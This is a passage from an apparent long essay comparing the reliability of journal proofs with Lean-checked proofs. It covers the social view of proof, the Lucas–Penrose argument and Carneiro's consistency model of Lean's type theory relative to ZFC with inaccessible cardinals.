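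It is hard to say which theory a published proof rests on because, according to Chow, mathematicians almost never state their axioms. If pressed, most name ZFC, although most cannot state its axioms precisely, let alone confirm that their proofs fit within it. Chow does not consider ZFC undisputed. In *Wittgenstein Inspired Skepticism*, another thread on the same mailing list, Chow (2017) mentions the mathematician Nik Weaver, who finds the usual justification for the universe of sets unconvincing.

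In Rodriguez Caballero's thread, Franck Slama went further. He thought that probably all mathematicians outside formal logic work in an unspecified theory, something like naive set theory, which is known to be inconsistent but works perfectly well for everyday mathematics. Joe Shipman thought this unfair, because these mathematicians never take the steps that lead to 0 = 1, and nobody knows whether the theory they "work in" allows those steps. As far as he could see, no mathematician outside logic and set theory uses anything beyond ZFC with an unlimited supply of inaccessible cardinals in everyday work. This theory assumes at least as much as Lean's, though Shipman added that most mathematicians work in weaker ones.

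Leaving the axioms unnamed does not reduce the risk. Mario Carneiro thought Rodriguez Caballero seemed to be implying that a theorem might be better left "foundationally ambiguous", on the presumption that a fairly weak logic suffices for it, than formalised in an unnecessarily strong one. But a proof uses whatever principles its steps need, whether or not the author names them. Chow gives the example of the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which in one familiar form is the statement that every bounded infinite sequence of rational numbers has a subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another. From this and a weak theory of "computable mathematics", one can derive every axiom of Peano arithmetic. An analyst who uses the theorem may never have thought about Peano arithmetic, but if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, so are the principles the analyst is using.

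When someone questions an assumption such as the existence of infinite sets or the axiom of choice, mathematicians often fall back on the more modest claim that everyone at least agrees that the theorems follow from the axioms. Klimpel (2017) quotes Chow's name for this, "retreat mode". Klimpel saw no need to retreat from a sceptic who is merely being difficult, and thought that a serious one deserves an answer to the specific concern. But a mathematician who does retreat is claiming exactly what a proof checker establishes, so the published proof no longer has any advantage over the checked one.

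### Moving to other axioms

Published mathematics might also be safer because it is not tied to one theory. Chow thinks that if Peano arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent, mathematicians would most likely analyse the contradiction and adopt other axioms that avoid it. He places axiom systems on a scale from very weak ones to very strong extensions of set theory, so an inconsistency in one need not affect them all. A journal proof that never mentioned ZFC could then remain in use unchanged, whereas a Lean proof would be tied to a theory that everyone had abandoned.

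This is a good reason to think that a contradiction would do less damage than it seems, but it applies to machine-checked proofs as well as journal proofs. Developers could remove the faulty principle from a proof assistant and rerun the old proofs to find which ones no longer worked. For journal proofs, experts would have to find the affected arguments by reading them. If "the foundation fails" means that it fails in a way that undermines this particular theorem, the number in the first row falls for both kinds of proof. The published proof would have an advantage only if its author did not use a principle that the formal version needed.

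### Whether people can see that a system is consistent

One could also deny that the risk is shared by claiming that people have an ability that no formal system has. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines. A machine follows definite rules from definite starting points, so its output corresponds to the theorems of some formal system. If that system is consistent and contains arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove. The machine therefore cannot produce the sentence as true, but a person who follows Gödel's argument can see that it is true. Building a better machine does not help, because the new machine has a Gödel sentence of its own, even if it keeps adding Gödel sentences as new axioms.

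The physicist Roger Penrose defended a version of the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and linked it to claims about consciousness and quantum physics. If people could see in this way that a system is consistent, a mathematician's judgement might offer an assurance that a proof checker could not.

The usual reply goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Gödel's theorem shows only that the Gödel sentence is true *if* the system is consistent. To see that the sentence is true, a person must first see that the system is consistent, and it is highly implausible that people can always do this. The machine's system can prove the same conditional statement too, as in the proof of the second theorem.

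Lucas anticipated the objection. He admitted that there is "no absolute proof" that the machine is consistent, and that at best we can say it is consistent if we are. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* notes that the argument then fails if human minds are inconsistent, or if nobody can establish that they are consistent.

The logician Solomon Feferman found it extremely implausible that the mind works like a computer, but he thought that Penrose's argument did nothing to support his own view. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, points out that a system's Gödel sentence is equivalent to the statement that the system is consistent, so seeing that one is true amounts to seeing that the other is. He also lists technical errors, such as Penrose's claim that adding a consistent system's Gödel sentence to it always gives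 another consistent system. One counterexample is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is this system, by Gödel's theorem. But its Gödel sentence implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which contradicts the added axiom. Feferman did not think that such errors were enough to defeat Penrose's case, but this one shows how easily an expert can misjudge whether a system is consistent.

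Raatikainen counts Gödel and Turing among those who found straightforward arguments of this kind flawed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a wide consensus that they fail. Gödel himself believed that the mind surpasses any finite machine, but he did not think his theorems alone proved it.

Even if Lucas were right, published proofs would not gain an advantage over machine-checked ones. People who can see that a system is consistent could apply the same insight to the theory behind Lean, so a checked proof would be as well founded as a published one. Published proofs would have an advantage only if the insight worked for ZFC and failed for Lean's theory. Lucas claimed that his argument applies to any consistent system with arithmetic, so it gives no reason to expect that difference.

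## The view that trust comes from mathematicians reading and using a proof

Comparing how many errors readers and checkers miss assumes that they do the same job, which the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) disputed in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They were attacking program verification, which tries to prove by formal logic that software meets its specification, and they based their attack on a claim about mathematics. They held that a written proof is only one step towards confidence in a theorem, and that mathematicians become confident by reading the proof, doubting it, restating it, generalising it and using it. They argued that a formal derivation never goes through this process because nobody wants to read one.

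If they are right, the regress about consistency matters less than it seems to. Nobody came to believe there are infinitely many primes by first checking that ZFC is consistent, so learning that ZFC cannot prove its own consistency need not weaken that belief.

### How a theorem comes to be believed

De Millo and colleagues follow a proof from the first time a mathematician explains it until it is taught in graduate courses. They say little about which mistakes each stage catches, though these differ a good deal from stage to stage.

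A mathematician with a new proof first explains it to others, at a colleague's blackboard, in a seminar or by phone to people in other cities. If nobody is interested or convinced, a wise mathematician reconsiders it. Colleagues are good at stopping ideas that cannot work, because they may know a counterexample or remember why the same approach failed before. They rarely catch mistakes in the details, because informal explanations leave the details out.

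Writing the argument out exposes more mistakes, often to the author. Hardy and Littlewood presented their first joint result to the London Mathematical Society in June 1911 but never published it, because they found that the proof was wrong. Referees then look for gaps in the submitted version. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* recalls the most famous success, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles announced the proof in June 1993, Nick Katz's questions during refereeing exposed a gap, and Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it a year later. The best experts available were reading the most important result in decades, and few papers get that kind of attention.

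Readers who believe a published proof put it into their own terms, and this often produces new proofs. Gauss found at least half a dozen for quadratic reciprocity, a law about square numbers and remainders, and mathematicians had more than fifty by 1979. A mistake peculiar to one proof does not affect the others. De Millo and colleagues describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find an error in the other's. A third group then produced an independent proof that agreed with the American result, which led the Japanese group to withdraw and think again. The new proof did not show where the mistake was, and close reading by highly motivated experts had failed to find it.

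Explaining a proof to people outside the original circle tends to expose steps that only looked obvious. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Mathematicians accepted it after several teams had checked the arguments and filled in the details in long expositions.

Generalising a theorem mostly catches faults in its statement. Euler's formula is the claim that a solid with flat faces satisfies *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and a cube with a smaller cubical cavity inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians reformulated the theorem for almost two hundred years before reaching its present form, which specifies exactly which solids it covers. The trouble lay in what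 "polyhedron" meant, so checking Euler's steps more carefully would not have helped.

Mathematicians also test a theorem by using it. A theorem may become a lemma in larger proofs, and if these never lead to a contradiction, people believe it more. The best evidence comes when a theorem or technique moves into another field. When Paul Cohen introduced forcing in the 1960s, as a method for showing that the axioms of set theory leave certain questions open, hardly anyone understood it. Other mathematicians then restated it in algebraic terms, generalised it and found the generalisations useful, and graduate students now learn it routinely. But using a theorem tests whether it is true, not whether its proof is correct, so a true theorem with a faulty proof could pass for ever.

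The process also works only on theorems that people care about. De Millo and colleagues quote an estimate by Stanislaw Ulam that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which everyone ignores. Trust in the ignored theorems can rest on little more than the author and a referee.

### Understanding as the aim of proof

The topologist William Thurston went further in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) and asked what proofs are for. He was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had proposed in 1993 that mathematicians clearly separate speculation from rigorous results. As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out, they had used Thurston's own work on three-dimensional spaces as an example of insufficient proof. He was therefore partly defending himself, which people who quote the essay often forget.

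Thurston argues that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that proofs matter as a way of passing it on. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a massive computation, and he thought the controversy that followed came from people wanting to know why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts that it was.

Thurston had also seen the effect of publishing theorems without helping others understand them. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and wrote them up in a forbidding style. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field, although plenty of good questions remained. For his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he sent informal notes to about 1,200 people. Some of them reported that their seminars spent three weeks on the details of a single section.

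This explains why mathematicians value proofs they can follow, but it does not show that such proofs are more trustworthy. Thurston argues for that separately. He says that people are poor at checking formal correctness but good at sensing when an idea is weak, and that the reliability of mathematics comes mainly from people thinking critically about ideas. His example is Wiles's proof, which experts judged basically correct long before anyone could check the details. They were right about the approach, but the proof as announced had a gap, which Katz found, so the details needed checking as well.

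Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, replied that Thurston was a mathematician of extraordinary power who should be careful about generalising from his own experience. This is a strong point, because only insiders have a feel for weak ideas. Thurston complains that mathematicians often cannot follow colloquium talks outside their own subfield.

Thurston also thought that "the foundations of mathematics are much shakier than the mathematics that we do". He cited Gödel's theorem as showing that no consistent formal system could serve as a basis for all of mathematics. This overstates the theorem, but his main point does not depend on it. If mathematicians understand a theorem in several ways, they can be confident in it before they agree on a foundation.

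### Relying on other people's proofs

As a graduate student, Thurston was surprised to learn that authors cite papers they have not fully read. Some well-known results had no written source, and specialists knew that certain published theorems were false. But when he asked, people could always give an explanation or point to someone who had one. He concluded that the people in a field hold most of its knowledge, and that the documents merely support it.

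Philosophers have asked whether believing a theorem on these terms counts as knowing it. In the 1980s John Hardwig argued that someone can have good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to think an expert has the evidence for it, even if they could not follow that evidence themselves. On this account, trust in other people's competence and honesty is a normal part of knowledge. More recently, Silvia De Toffoli has argued that mathematical justification is fallible. On her view, a mathematician can be justified in believing a theorem by an argument that meets the community's standards and has survived expert checking, even if a gap found later shows that the argument was never strictly a proof.

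*Epistemic Value of Proof* takes the more radical position that an informal proof's value has nothing to do with whether it can be formalised. On this account, a formal error matters only as a sign that the reasoning differs from reasoning that has succeeded elsewhere.

De Millo and colleagues say that mathematicians who regard a theorem as established believe it could in principle be derived in formal logic, although nobody has written out the derivation. Defenders of proof checkers can argue that if the social process was always a way of judging whether a derivation exists, then having the derivation is better evidence than the judgement.

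A defender of the community view can answer that having a derivation means little unless the theory is sound. Decades of using and connecting theorems give some evidence about the theory's soundness, and a checker gives none. This seems to me the best version of the view, but the evidence concerns the theory as a whole. It therefore supports a Lean theorem as well as a journal theorem, to the extent that Lean's theory is the one people have been using.

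### What a checker cannot supply

A checker cannot choose its own axioms, so people have to decide which ones are worth using. Few of them do so by reading proofs. Most rely on a long tradition of work in set theory, as do users of proof assistants.

A checker also cannot judge whether a result fits with the rest of mathematics. If a theorem contradicts what experts expect, they look for a mistake in the proof or the definitions, whereas a kernel accepts a surprising theorem as readily as an expected one. But people can make this comparison for formal proofs too. After the release of the Riemann proof, the number theorist Andrew Sutherland chose to combine it with separately formalised equivalences to obtain arithmetical inequalities that do not involve the zeros of the zeta function, and Lean checked the derivation.

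The community view is most persuasive about repairing proofs, which was also behind Granville's worry that formal proofs are fragile. Wiles and Taylor could close the gap in Wiles's proof because they knew what the missing step was for, whereas nobody knew the Riemann proof that well when it appeared. But formal proofs are easier to rework than this suggests. Five days after the Riemann proof came out, a rewrite proved the same five theorems in 112,827 lines, about 1/150 of the original length, although nobody had yet written out the full argument for human readers.

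### The argument in 2026

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, two of the 1979 paper's three authors, returned to the subject in *The Industrialization of Noise* after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. They doubt the checkers, but even if the specification, the software and the proof are all flawless, their response is "So what?" A Lean check conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified. DeMillo and Lipton put the usefulness of a manuscript at effectively zero if a graduate student cannot learn a new way of thinking from it.

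DeMillo and Lipton also argue that proofs now take almost no effort to produce but as much as ever to read, so a company that publishes hundreds at once leaves mathematicians to sort through them. They suggest that AI companies instead submit one interesting result to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts, and send someone to explain it and take questions.

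The complaint about attention is fair, but it concerns how OpenAI published. An unread theorem may still be true and useful as a lemma. DeMillo and Lipton also treat OpenAI's withdrawal of several manuscripts as a sign that the automated pipeline is fragile. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and that the three OpenAI had retracted by then, because of a sign error, had none. The retractions therefore look more like an argument for machine checking.

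On a milder version of the view, a checked theorem is true but its proof may still lack insight. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines a machine producing a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would then know that the theorem holds but lack the ideas that made Wiles's proof important. Terence Tao similarly remarked that a machine proof can pass every test and "lack the penumbra of additional insight" that people generate when they find a proof themselves (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture and led the project to formalise the proof, instead emphasises that mathematics should be consistent and reliable enough for science to depend on (*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026).

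Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician, believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Prompts. Descartes advised accepting nothing until one is entirely convinced of it, and by that standard Friedman cannot know that OpenAI's results are true without studying them. The post borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Someone who tries to picture a straight line meeting a circle in three points will fail, and the failure convinces them that two is the limit. Friedman sees Lean as a mechanical sceptic that resists every claim, but finds it an unsatisfying substitute for a human one.

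### Authority behind published proofs

By Friedman's standard, hardly anyone knows Fermat's Last Theorem, and possibly nobody knows the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof of the classification runs to hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, no referee read the whole of it. Specialists announced the proof complete in 1983, and everyone who cited the theorem over the next two decades was relying on other people's word. But one case remained open until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in more than twelve hundred pages.

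Referees often rely on authority too. The same history cites Melvyn Nathanson's opinion that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed, and interviews in which editors of leading journals said they judge importance first and check correctness later, without guaranteeing it. So a reader who trusts a journal is also appealing to authority, usually that of an anonymous referee whose report nobody else can see, whereas anyone can repeat a Lean check.

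Repeating the check does not give anyone the kind of conviction that Friedman wants, and its defenders do not say that it does. The blogger sunshowers (2026), in *When science communicators spread misinformation*, argues that the purpose of a formal system is to separate whether a statement is valid from whether anyone understands it. Sunshowers was responding to the astrophysicist Angela Collier, who had joked that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 250,000 pages long, "so you cannot check it". Anyone with enough computing power can check a proof of that length, even though nobody can read it.

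### A dispute that readers have not settled

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers *a* + *b* = *c* with no common factor. Let *d* be the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. For 1 + 8 = 9, those primes are 2 and 3, so *d* is 6, which is less than *c*. According to the conjecture, *c* rarely exceeds *d* by much. More exactly, for every ε > 0, only finitely many such triples have *c* greater than *d* to the power 1 + ε.

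In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four long papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture using a new framework called inter-universal Teichmüller theory. A few months later the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2012) applied the community view to his claim in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*. She held that an argument is a proof only if its author can readily convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job. Since Mochizuki had not done so, she concluded that the conjecture was unproved.

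Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported in 2018 that Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture had a gap at Corollary 3.12, and that no small change could repair it. Mochizuki rejected their reading. In 2021 his own institute's journal published the papers, after a special committee that excluded him handled the decision. Most number theorists still did not accept the proof. Kirti Joshi's *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) took a position between the two sides. The proof compares and averages quantities that come from many different structures of a certain kind. Joshi thinks Mochizuki was right that a suitable theory of these structures exists. But he also thinks Mochizuki's methods fail to show that there is more than one such structure, so the published argument is incomplete.

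Mochizuki has since turned to Lean. Mochizuki (2025) called formalising the theory an important goal, and *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents first steps, with skeletal code for the passage to Corollary 3.12. He describes formalisation as a tool for communication as well as verification, which is understandable because mathematicians have told him for more than a decade that they cannot follow his argument. The report is preliminary, and nobody has formalised the whole argument.

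On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the abc conjecture, found with Claude, along with solutions to several other major problems in number theory. Julien Lausson (2026), in *C'est énorme pour la théorie des nombres*, reports that Alpöge released 41 files, none of which contains a proof. Peter Woit (2026), in *The Singularity*, could not find the new definition that Alpöge says everything depends on. So as of 9 December mathematicians had accepted no published proof of the conjecture, and others had no proof to run through a checker. A checked proof would show that the conjecture is true, but not whether Mochizuki's argument works.

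O'Neil's criterion gives a clear answer about abc, because the proof has not convinced people, but it does not show who is right about Corollary 3.12. To settle that by reading, experts must be willing to spend years on an unfamiliar theory, and the few who have done so disagree. A complete formalisation could settle it, though if the attempt failed, Mochizuki's defenders might still blame the translation into Lean.

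### Communities around formal libraries

The 1979 paper predicted that "no community could develop" around formal verifications of programs. It argued that verifying one program does nothing to help with the next, so nobody could use another person's verification and nobody would read it.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who answered the paper in a *Letter to the Editor*, thought that it made excellent observations but drew wrong conclusions about verification. Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, could point to verified compilers and verified parts of operating systems. They agree that proof is unavoidably social and deny that formal checking is opposed to that. (James Fetzer had raised a separate objection in 1988, that no proof about a program covers the physical machine that runs it.)

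Asperti and colleagues also answer the objection that formal proofs would be too long. De Millo and colleagues had cited an estimate that deriving one of Ramanujan's conjectures from set theory and elementary analysis would take two thousand pages, and that a derivation from first principles would be far longer. But a checker can check each lemma once and then use it, so the proof does not need to be expanded down to the axioms. Similarly, programmers write in high-level languages and leave the machine code to the compiler.

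Reuse of this kind gives people a reason to care about each other's formal proofs. In December 2020 Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem he himself was not sure of. Johan Commelin led the project, known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment, and finished it in July 2022 with many contributors, whose names are listed in Seewoo Lee's *(auto)formalization, but why* (2026). Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains that he uses Lean mainly because Mathlib already contains so much. It also gives instructions that any mathematician with access to a leading AI model can follow to check their own papers.

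The Riemann proof also attracted interest, and dozens of people rebuilt it on their own machines within a day. Three days after the certification, three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration whose goals included writing a proof that people can read.

De Millo and colleagues were right that hardly anyone would read the derivations. Mathlib users read its definitions and statements and leave most of the rest to the kernel. Woit complains that recent results have mostly arrived as vast amounts of Lean code that no human can read, so almost everyone has to wait for those with the best AI agents to make it readable.

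## How a proof checker is proved consistent, and what that proof assumes

Mathlib users who leave the derivations to Lean's kernel rely on the theory behind it, which few of them have studied. Mario Carneiro's 2019 master's thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, proves that this theory is consistent if a certain extension of ZFC is. A sceptic can fairly object that this only moves the doubt to set theory. The value of the result depends on how strong that set theory is and whether it agrees with Lean about ordinary mathematics.

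### Models and relative consistency proofs

A model of a theory is an interpretation of its language under which all its axioms are true. A theory with a model is consistent, because only true statements can be inferred from true ones, and a statement and its negation are never both true in the same model. Logicians usually build the model from the objects of another theory. This gives a relative consistency proof, which shows that the first theory is consistent if the second is.

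Nineteenth-century geometers did this for a geometry in which Euclid's parallel postulate fails. They took "point" to mean a point inside a fixed circle, and "line" to mean a chord of that circle. Many chords pass through a given point without meeting a given chord inside the circle, so the postulate fails, while Euclid's other axioms hold once distance is suitably redefined. A contradiction in the new geometry would translate into a contradiction about chords, which would be a contradiction in Euclid's own geometry.

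### Carneiro's model of Lean

Carneiro's model interprets everything in Lean as a set:

| In Lean | In the model |
|---|---|
| A false proposition | The empty set |
| A true proposition | A set with one element, written • |
| A proof | The element • |
| The type of natural numbers | A countable set |
| The type of functions from *A* to *B* | The set of all functions from *A*'s set to *B*'s set |
| A universe, or type of types | A stage of the set hierarchy |

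The set hierarchy starts from the empty set. Each new stage consists of all subsets of the stage before, and after infinitely many stages, the next one collects everything so far. Stage number κ is written *V*_κ. For each universe of types, the model cuts the hierarchy off at one stage, and the main difficulty is choosing that stage.

Lean requires a universe to be closed under forming function types. If *A* is in a universe, and so is a type *B*(*x*) for each *x* in *A*, then the type of functions that send each *x* to an element of *B*(*x*) must be there too. Suppose the model's universe were the first stage of the set hierarchy that contains the natural numbers, the set of all their subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on. Each of these sets would belong to the universe, but a function that picks one element from each of them could fall outside it. An inaccessible cardinal κ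 avoids this problem because *V*_κ is closed under power sets and under unions of fewer than κ of its members. The model therefore uses a new inaccessible cardinal for each universe.

Carneiro then shows, rule by rule, that if Lean gives an expression *e* the type α, the set for *e* is an element of the set for α. Some cases are easy. A function from *A* to *B*, applied to an element of *A*, gives an element of *B*, in the model as in Lean. Lean counts any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, which holds in the model because a proposition's set has at most one element. One of Lean's three standard axioms makes propositions equal if each implies the other, which holds because the sets for two such propositions are either both empty or both {•}. The axiom of choice holds in the model because ZFC includes it. For the theorem `both`, which derives "*b* and *a*" from *a* and *b*, the model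 amounts to a truth table with four rows.

Other cases take more work. The translation treats propositions differently from other types, so Carneiro first had to prove that any two types Lean assigns to the same expression count as equal. Lean also lets users define new types by listing the ways to construct their elements. He reduced all such definitions to a few basic types, mainly a general type of trees, so the model has to cover only those.

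`False` has no constructors, so the model assigns it the empty set. If Lean had a proof of `False`, the model would assign that proof an element of the empty set, which is impossible. So Lean's theory is consistent if the set theory used to build the model is.

Lean's checker accepts slightly less than its theory allows. This does not affect its consistency, because a checker that accepts only part of what a consistent theory proves cannot accept a contradiction.

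The 2019 proof is about Lean 3. Carneiro writes in *Lean4Lean* that it no longer applies directly to Lean 4 because of two additions to the theory. One is nested inductive types, such as a type of trees in which each node holds a list of trees. The other is a new rule for when two records count as equal. Sebastian Ullrich's dissertation covers some of the changes.

### Werner's translation of sets into types

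Benjamin Werner had worked in the other direction in 1997 by building a model of set theory inside type theory. He represented each set as a tree, made up of a type whose elements label the branches and a further tree at the end of each branch. The empty set is a tree with no branches, and the set whose only element is the empty set has one branch leading to that tree. Two trees count as the same set if every branch of each matches some branch of the other, so listing an element twice makes no difference. One tree is an element of another if it matches the tree at the end of one of the other's branches.

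The branch labels come from one universe, and the trees belong to the next universe up. With more universes, Lean can therefore build larger collections of trees, which satisfy stronger axioms. Bresolin and Mamino state that universes up to level *n* + 1 suffice for a model of ZFC with *n* − 1 inaccessible cardinals.

Werner needed to add a form of the axiom of choice to his type theory. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) shows that much less is enough to prove the consistency of ZF, which is set theory without choice. The proof uses only excluded middle (the principle that every proposition is true or false) and two universes above the propositions.

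Hales recommends Werner's paper to mathematicians used to set theory, as some reassurance that they can translate their work into type theory and back. Together, the translations also show that Carneiro could not have assumed much less, because Lean can build models of ZFC with any given finite number of inaccessible cardinals, and a proof that Lean is consistent has to assume at least that much.

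### How many inaccessible cardinals

Accounts of Lean's strength state the assumption about inaccessible cardinals differently. The abstract of Carneiro's thesis, reproduced in Broekhoff's *Don't trust, verify* (2025), uses ZFC plus an axiom scheme (an infinite list of axioms), which states for each *n* that there are at least *n* inaccessible cardinals. The abstract of Bresolin and Mamino instead adds a single axiom, that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Carneiro has also used the looser wording "countably many" in the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of the Lean community's online discussions.

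The single axiom implies every axiom in the scheme, but the scheme does not imply the single axiom. The finite case helps explain why. If κ is an inaccessible cardinal, then *V*_κ is a model of ZFC, and any inaccessible cardinals below κ are still inaccessible in that model. Given *n* + 1 inaccessible cardinals, taking κ to be the largest therefore makes *V*_κ a model of ZFC with *n* inaccessible cardinals. So ZFC with *n* + 1 inaccessible cardinals proves that ZFC with *n* is consistent.

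Now assume the single axiom:

1. For every *n*, some inaccessible cardinal has *n* others below it, so ZFC with at least *n* inaccessible cardinals has a model and is consistent.
2. A contradiction derived from the scheme would use only finitely many of its axioms, and all of those follow from "there are at least *n*" for some *n*.
3. That would contradict step 1, so ZFC with the scheme is consistent.

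ZFC with the single axiom therefore proves that ZFC with the scheme is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC with the scheme cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so it is the weaker theory.

Lean has the same strength as ZFC with the scheme. Carneiro's argument turns any contradiction in Lean into one in ZFC with the scheme, and it is elementary enough to carry out in Lean. So if Lean proved that ZFC with the scheme is consistent, it would also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent Lean cannot prove that ZFC with the scheme is consistent, although ZFC with the single axiom can.

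Taken literally, the wording in Bresolin and Mamino's abstract is therefore too strong, as is their remark that Lean proves the consistency of ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. This does not affect their proofs, which use the scheme correctly in both directions by choosing an *n* large enough for the proof at hand.

### Whether Lean and set theory prove the same theorems

Two theories can prove different things even if each is consistent whenever the other is. ZFC and ZFC plus the false axiom that ZFC is inconsistent are an example. Carneiro's and Werner's results therefore left open whether a Lean proof of, say, the twin prime conjecture would convince a set theorist. *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?* (Rute, 2025) put the question to the Lean community on 31 December 2025. Rute had more or less taken the answer for granted, and had once said so online,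 but now had doubts.

Bresolin and Mamino proved that the answer is yes for every statement of second-order arithmetic, whose variables range over natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. If the scheme replaces their single axiom, the theorem is that ZFC with the scheme proves such a statement exactly when Lean does. Second-order arithmetic also covers real numbers and continuous functions, because sets of natural numbers can encode them. This encoding does not extend to all functions from real numbers to real numbers, so the theorem leaves out statements such as the continuum hypothesis, which concerns arbitrary sets of reals.

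To get from set theory to Lean, Bresolin and Mamino start with a proof that uses at most *n* inaccessible cardinals. Werner's translation turns it into a Lean proof about trees, including the trees that represent natural numbers. They then prove that these trees correspond one to one with Lean's own natural numbers, that addition and multiplication agree, and that the same holds for sets of numbers. They have checked this step in Lean.

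The step is necessary because a model can satisfy every axiom of ZFC and still be wrong about arithmetic. For example, Lean can also build a model of ZFC plus the false axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. The "natural numbers" of that model include one that supposedly encodes a proof of a contradiction, so they cannot be the same as Lean's.

To get from Lean to set theory, one applies Carneiro's model to a Lean proof and shows that the set the model assigns to a statement of second-order arithmetic is nonempty exactly when the statement is true of the ordinary natural numbers.

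This answers much of the worry about unfamiliar foundations. However hard Lean's rules are to survey, any statement of second-order arithmetic that can be proved in Lean can already be proved in ZFC with the scheme, so the remaining doubt is about ZFC and the scheme.

### Friedman's demand for proofs in set theory

The logician Harvey Friedman thinks that once Lean has certified a theorem, "it must export a primitive notation ZFC proof", and he was surprised that it does not. He would allow inaccessible cardinals "as a scheme", and does not mind what Lean does internally. theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted his remark, dated 10 October 2026, on Mastodon with a row of laughing faces.

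The demand is more reasonable than the laughing faces suggest. Bresolin and Mamino's argument implies that the exported proofs exist for statements of second-order arithmetic, and the two describe how to produce them. This would require formalising Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF, the version of Isabelle based on set theory. Alexander Krauss and Andreas Schropp have already built a similar translator for Isabelle's higher-order logic. Bresolin and Mamino call the task nontrivial and are unsure whether the translator would be practical. One likely obstacle is length, because a proof in primitive notation would have to include many calculations that the kernel does silently.

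Exporting to plain ZFC, without inaccessible cardinals, would be harder. Kevin Buzzard, who is formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, insists that Wiles's proof does not need them. He reports in the Zulip Chat Archive that Carneiro has considered processing finished Lean proofs to show that they could do without inaccessible cardinals, but that this is apparently hard because universes are everywhere in Lean's theory.

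An exported proof would mainly help people who distrust the software, since a very simple program could check it. It would do less for people who distrust the theory, because Bresolin and Mamino's theorem already connects Lean to the set theory that the exported proof would use.

### Two consistency proofs inside HOL Light

Carneiro's proof is on paper, and a natural next step is to check it with a proof assistant. If the proof assistant uses the same theory that the proof is about, Gödel's second theorem implies that the theory, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. The proof must then either add an assumption or establish a weaker result.

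In 2006 John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, showed two ways to prove a proof checker consistent. HOL Light has a kernel of only about 400 lines, and Harrison modelled its logic inside HOL Light itself, leaving out the rules for new definitions. He first proved that the logic is consistent without the axiom of infinity, which says that an infinite type exists. This proof covers only part of the system, because without that axiom there is no arithmetic, which nearly all the mathematics done in HOL Light needs.

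Harrison also proved that the whole logic, including the axiom of infinity, is consistent. To do this, he added a new axiom to HOL Light that supplies a type too large to be reached by taking power sets of smaller collections. The proof therefore uses a stronger theory than the one it is about.

The extra axiom is needed because a model of the full logic has to contain the natural numbers, the set of all their subsets, the set of all subsets of that set, and so on without end. HOL Light has a type for each of these sets, but no single type large enough to hold them all. Without the axiom of infinity, every type in the model can be finite, so the extra axiom is not needed.

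The recent Isabelle proofs about higher-order logic have the same limit. In *HOL in HOL over a set-theoretic universe*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) had to add the axioms of set theory to Isabelle to include the axiom of infinity. They describe the result as a relative consistency proof at the strength of ZF.

### con-leche, a Lean checker with a consistency proof

Harrison's proofs are about a model of a kernel. After several kernel bugs were discovered in the summer of 2026, Joachim Breitner set out to write a working Lean checker that comes with a consistency proof.

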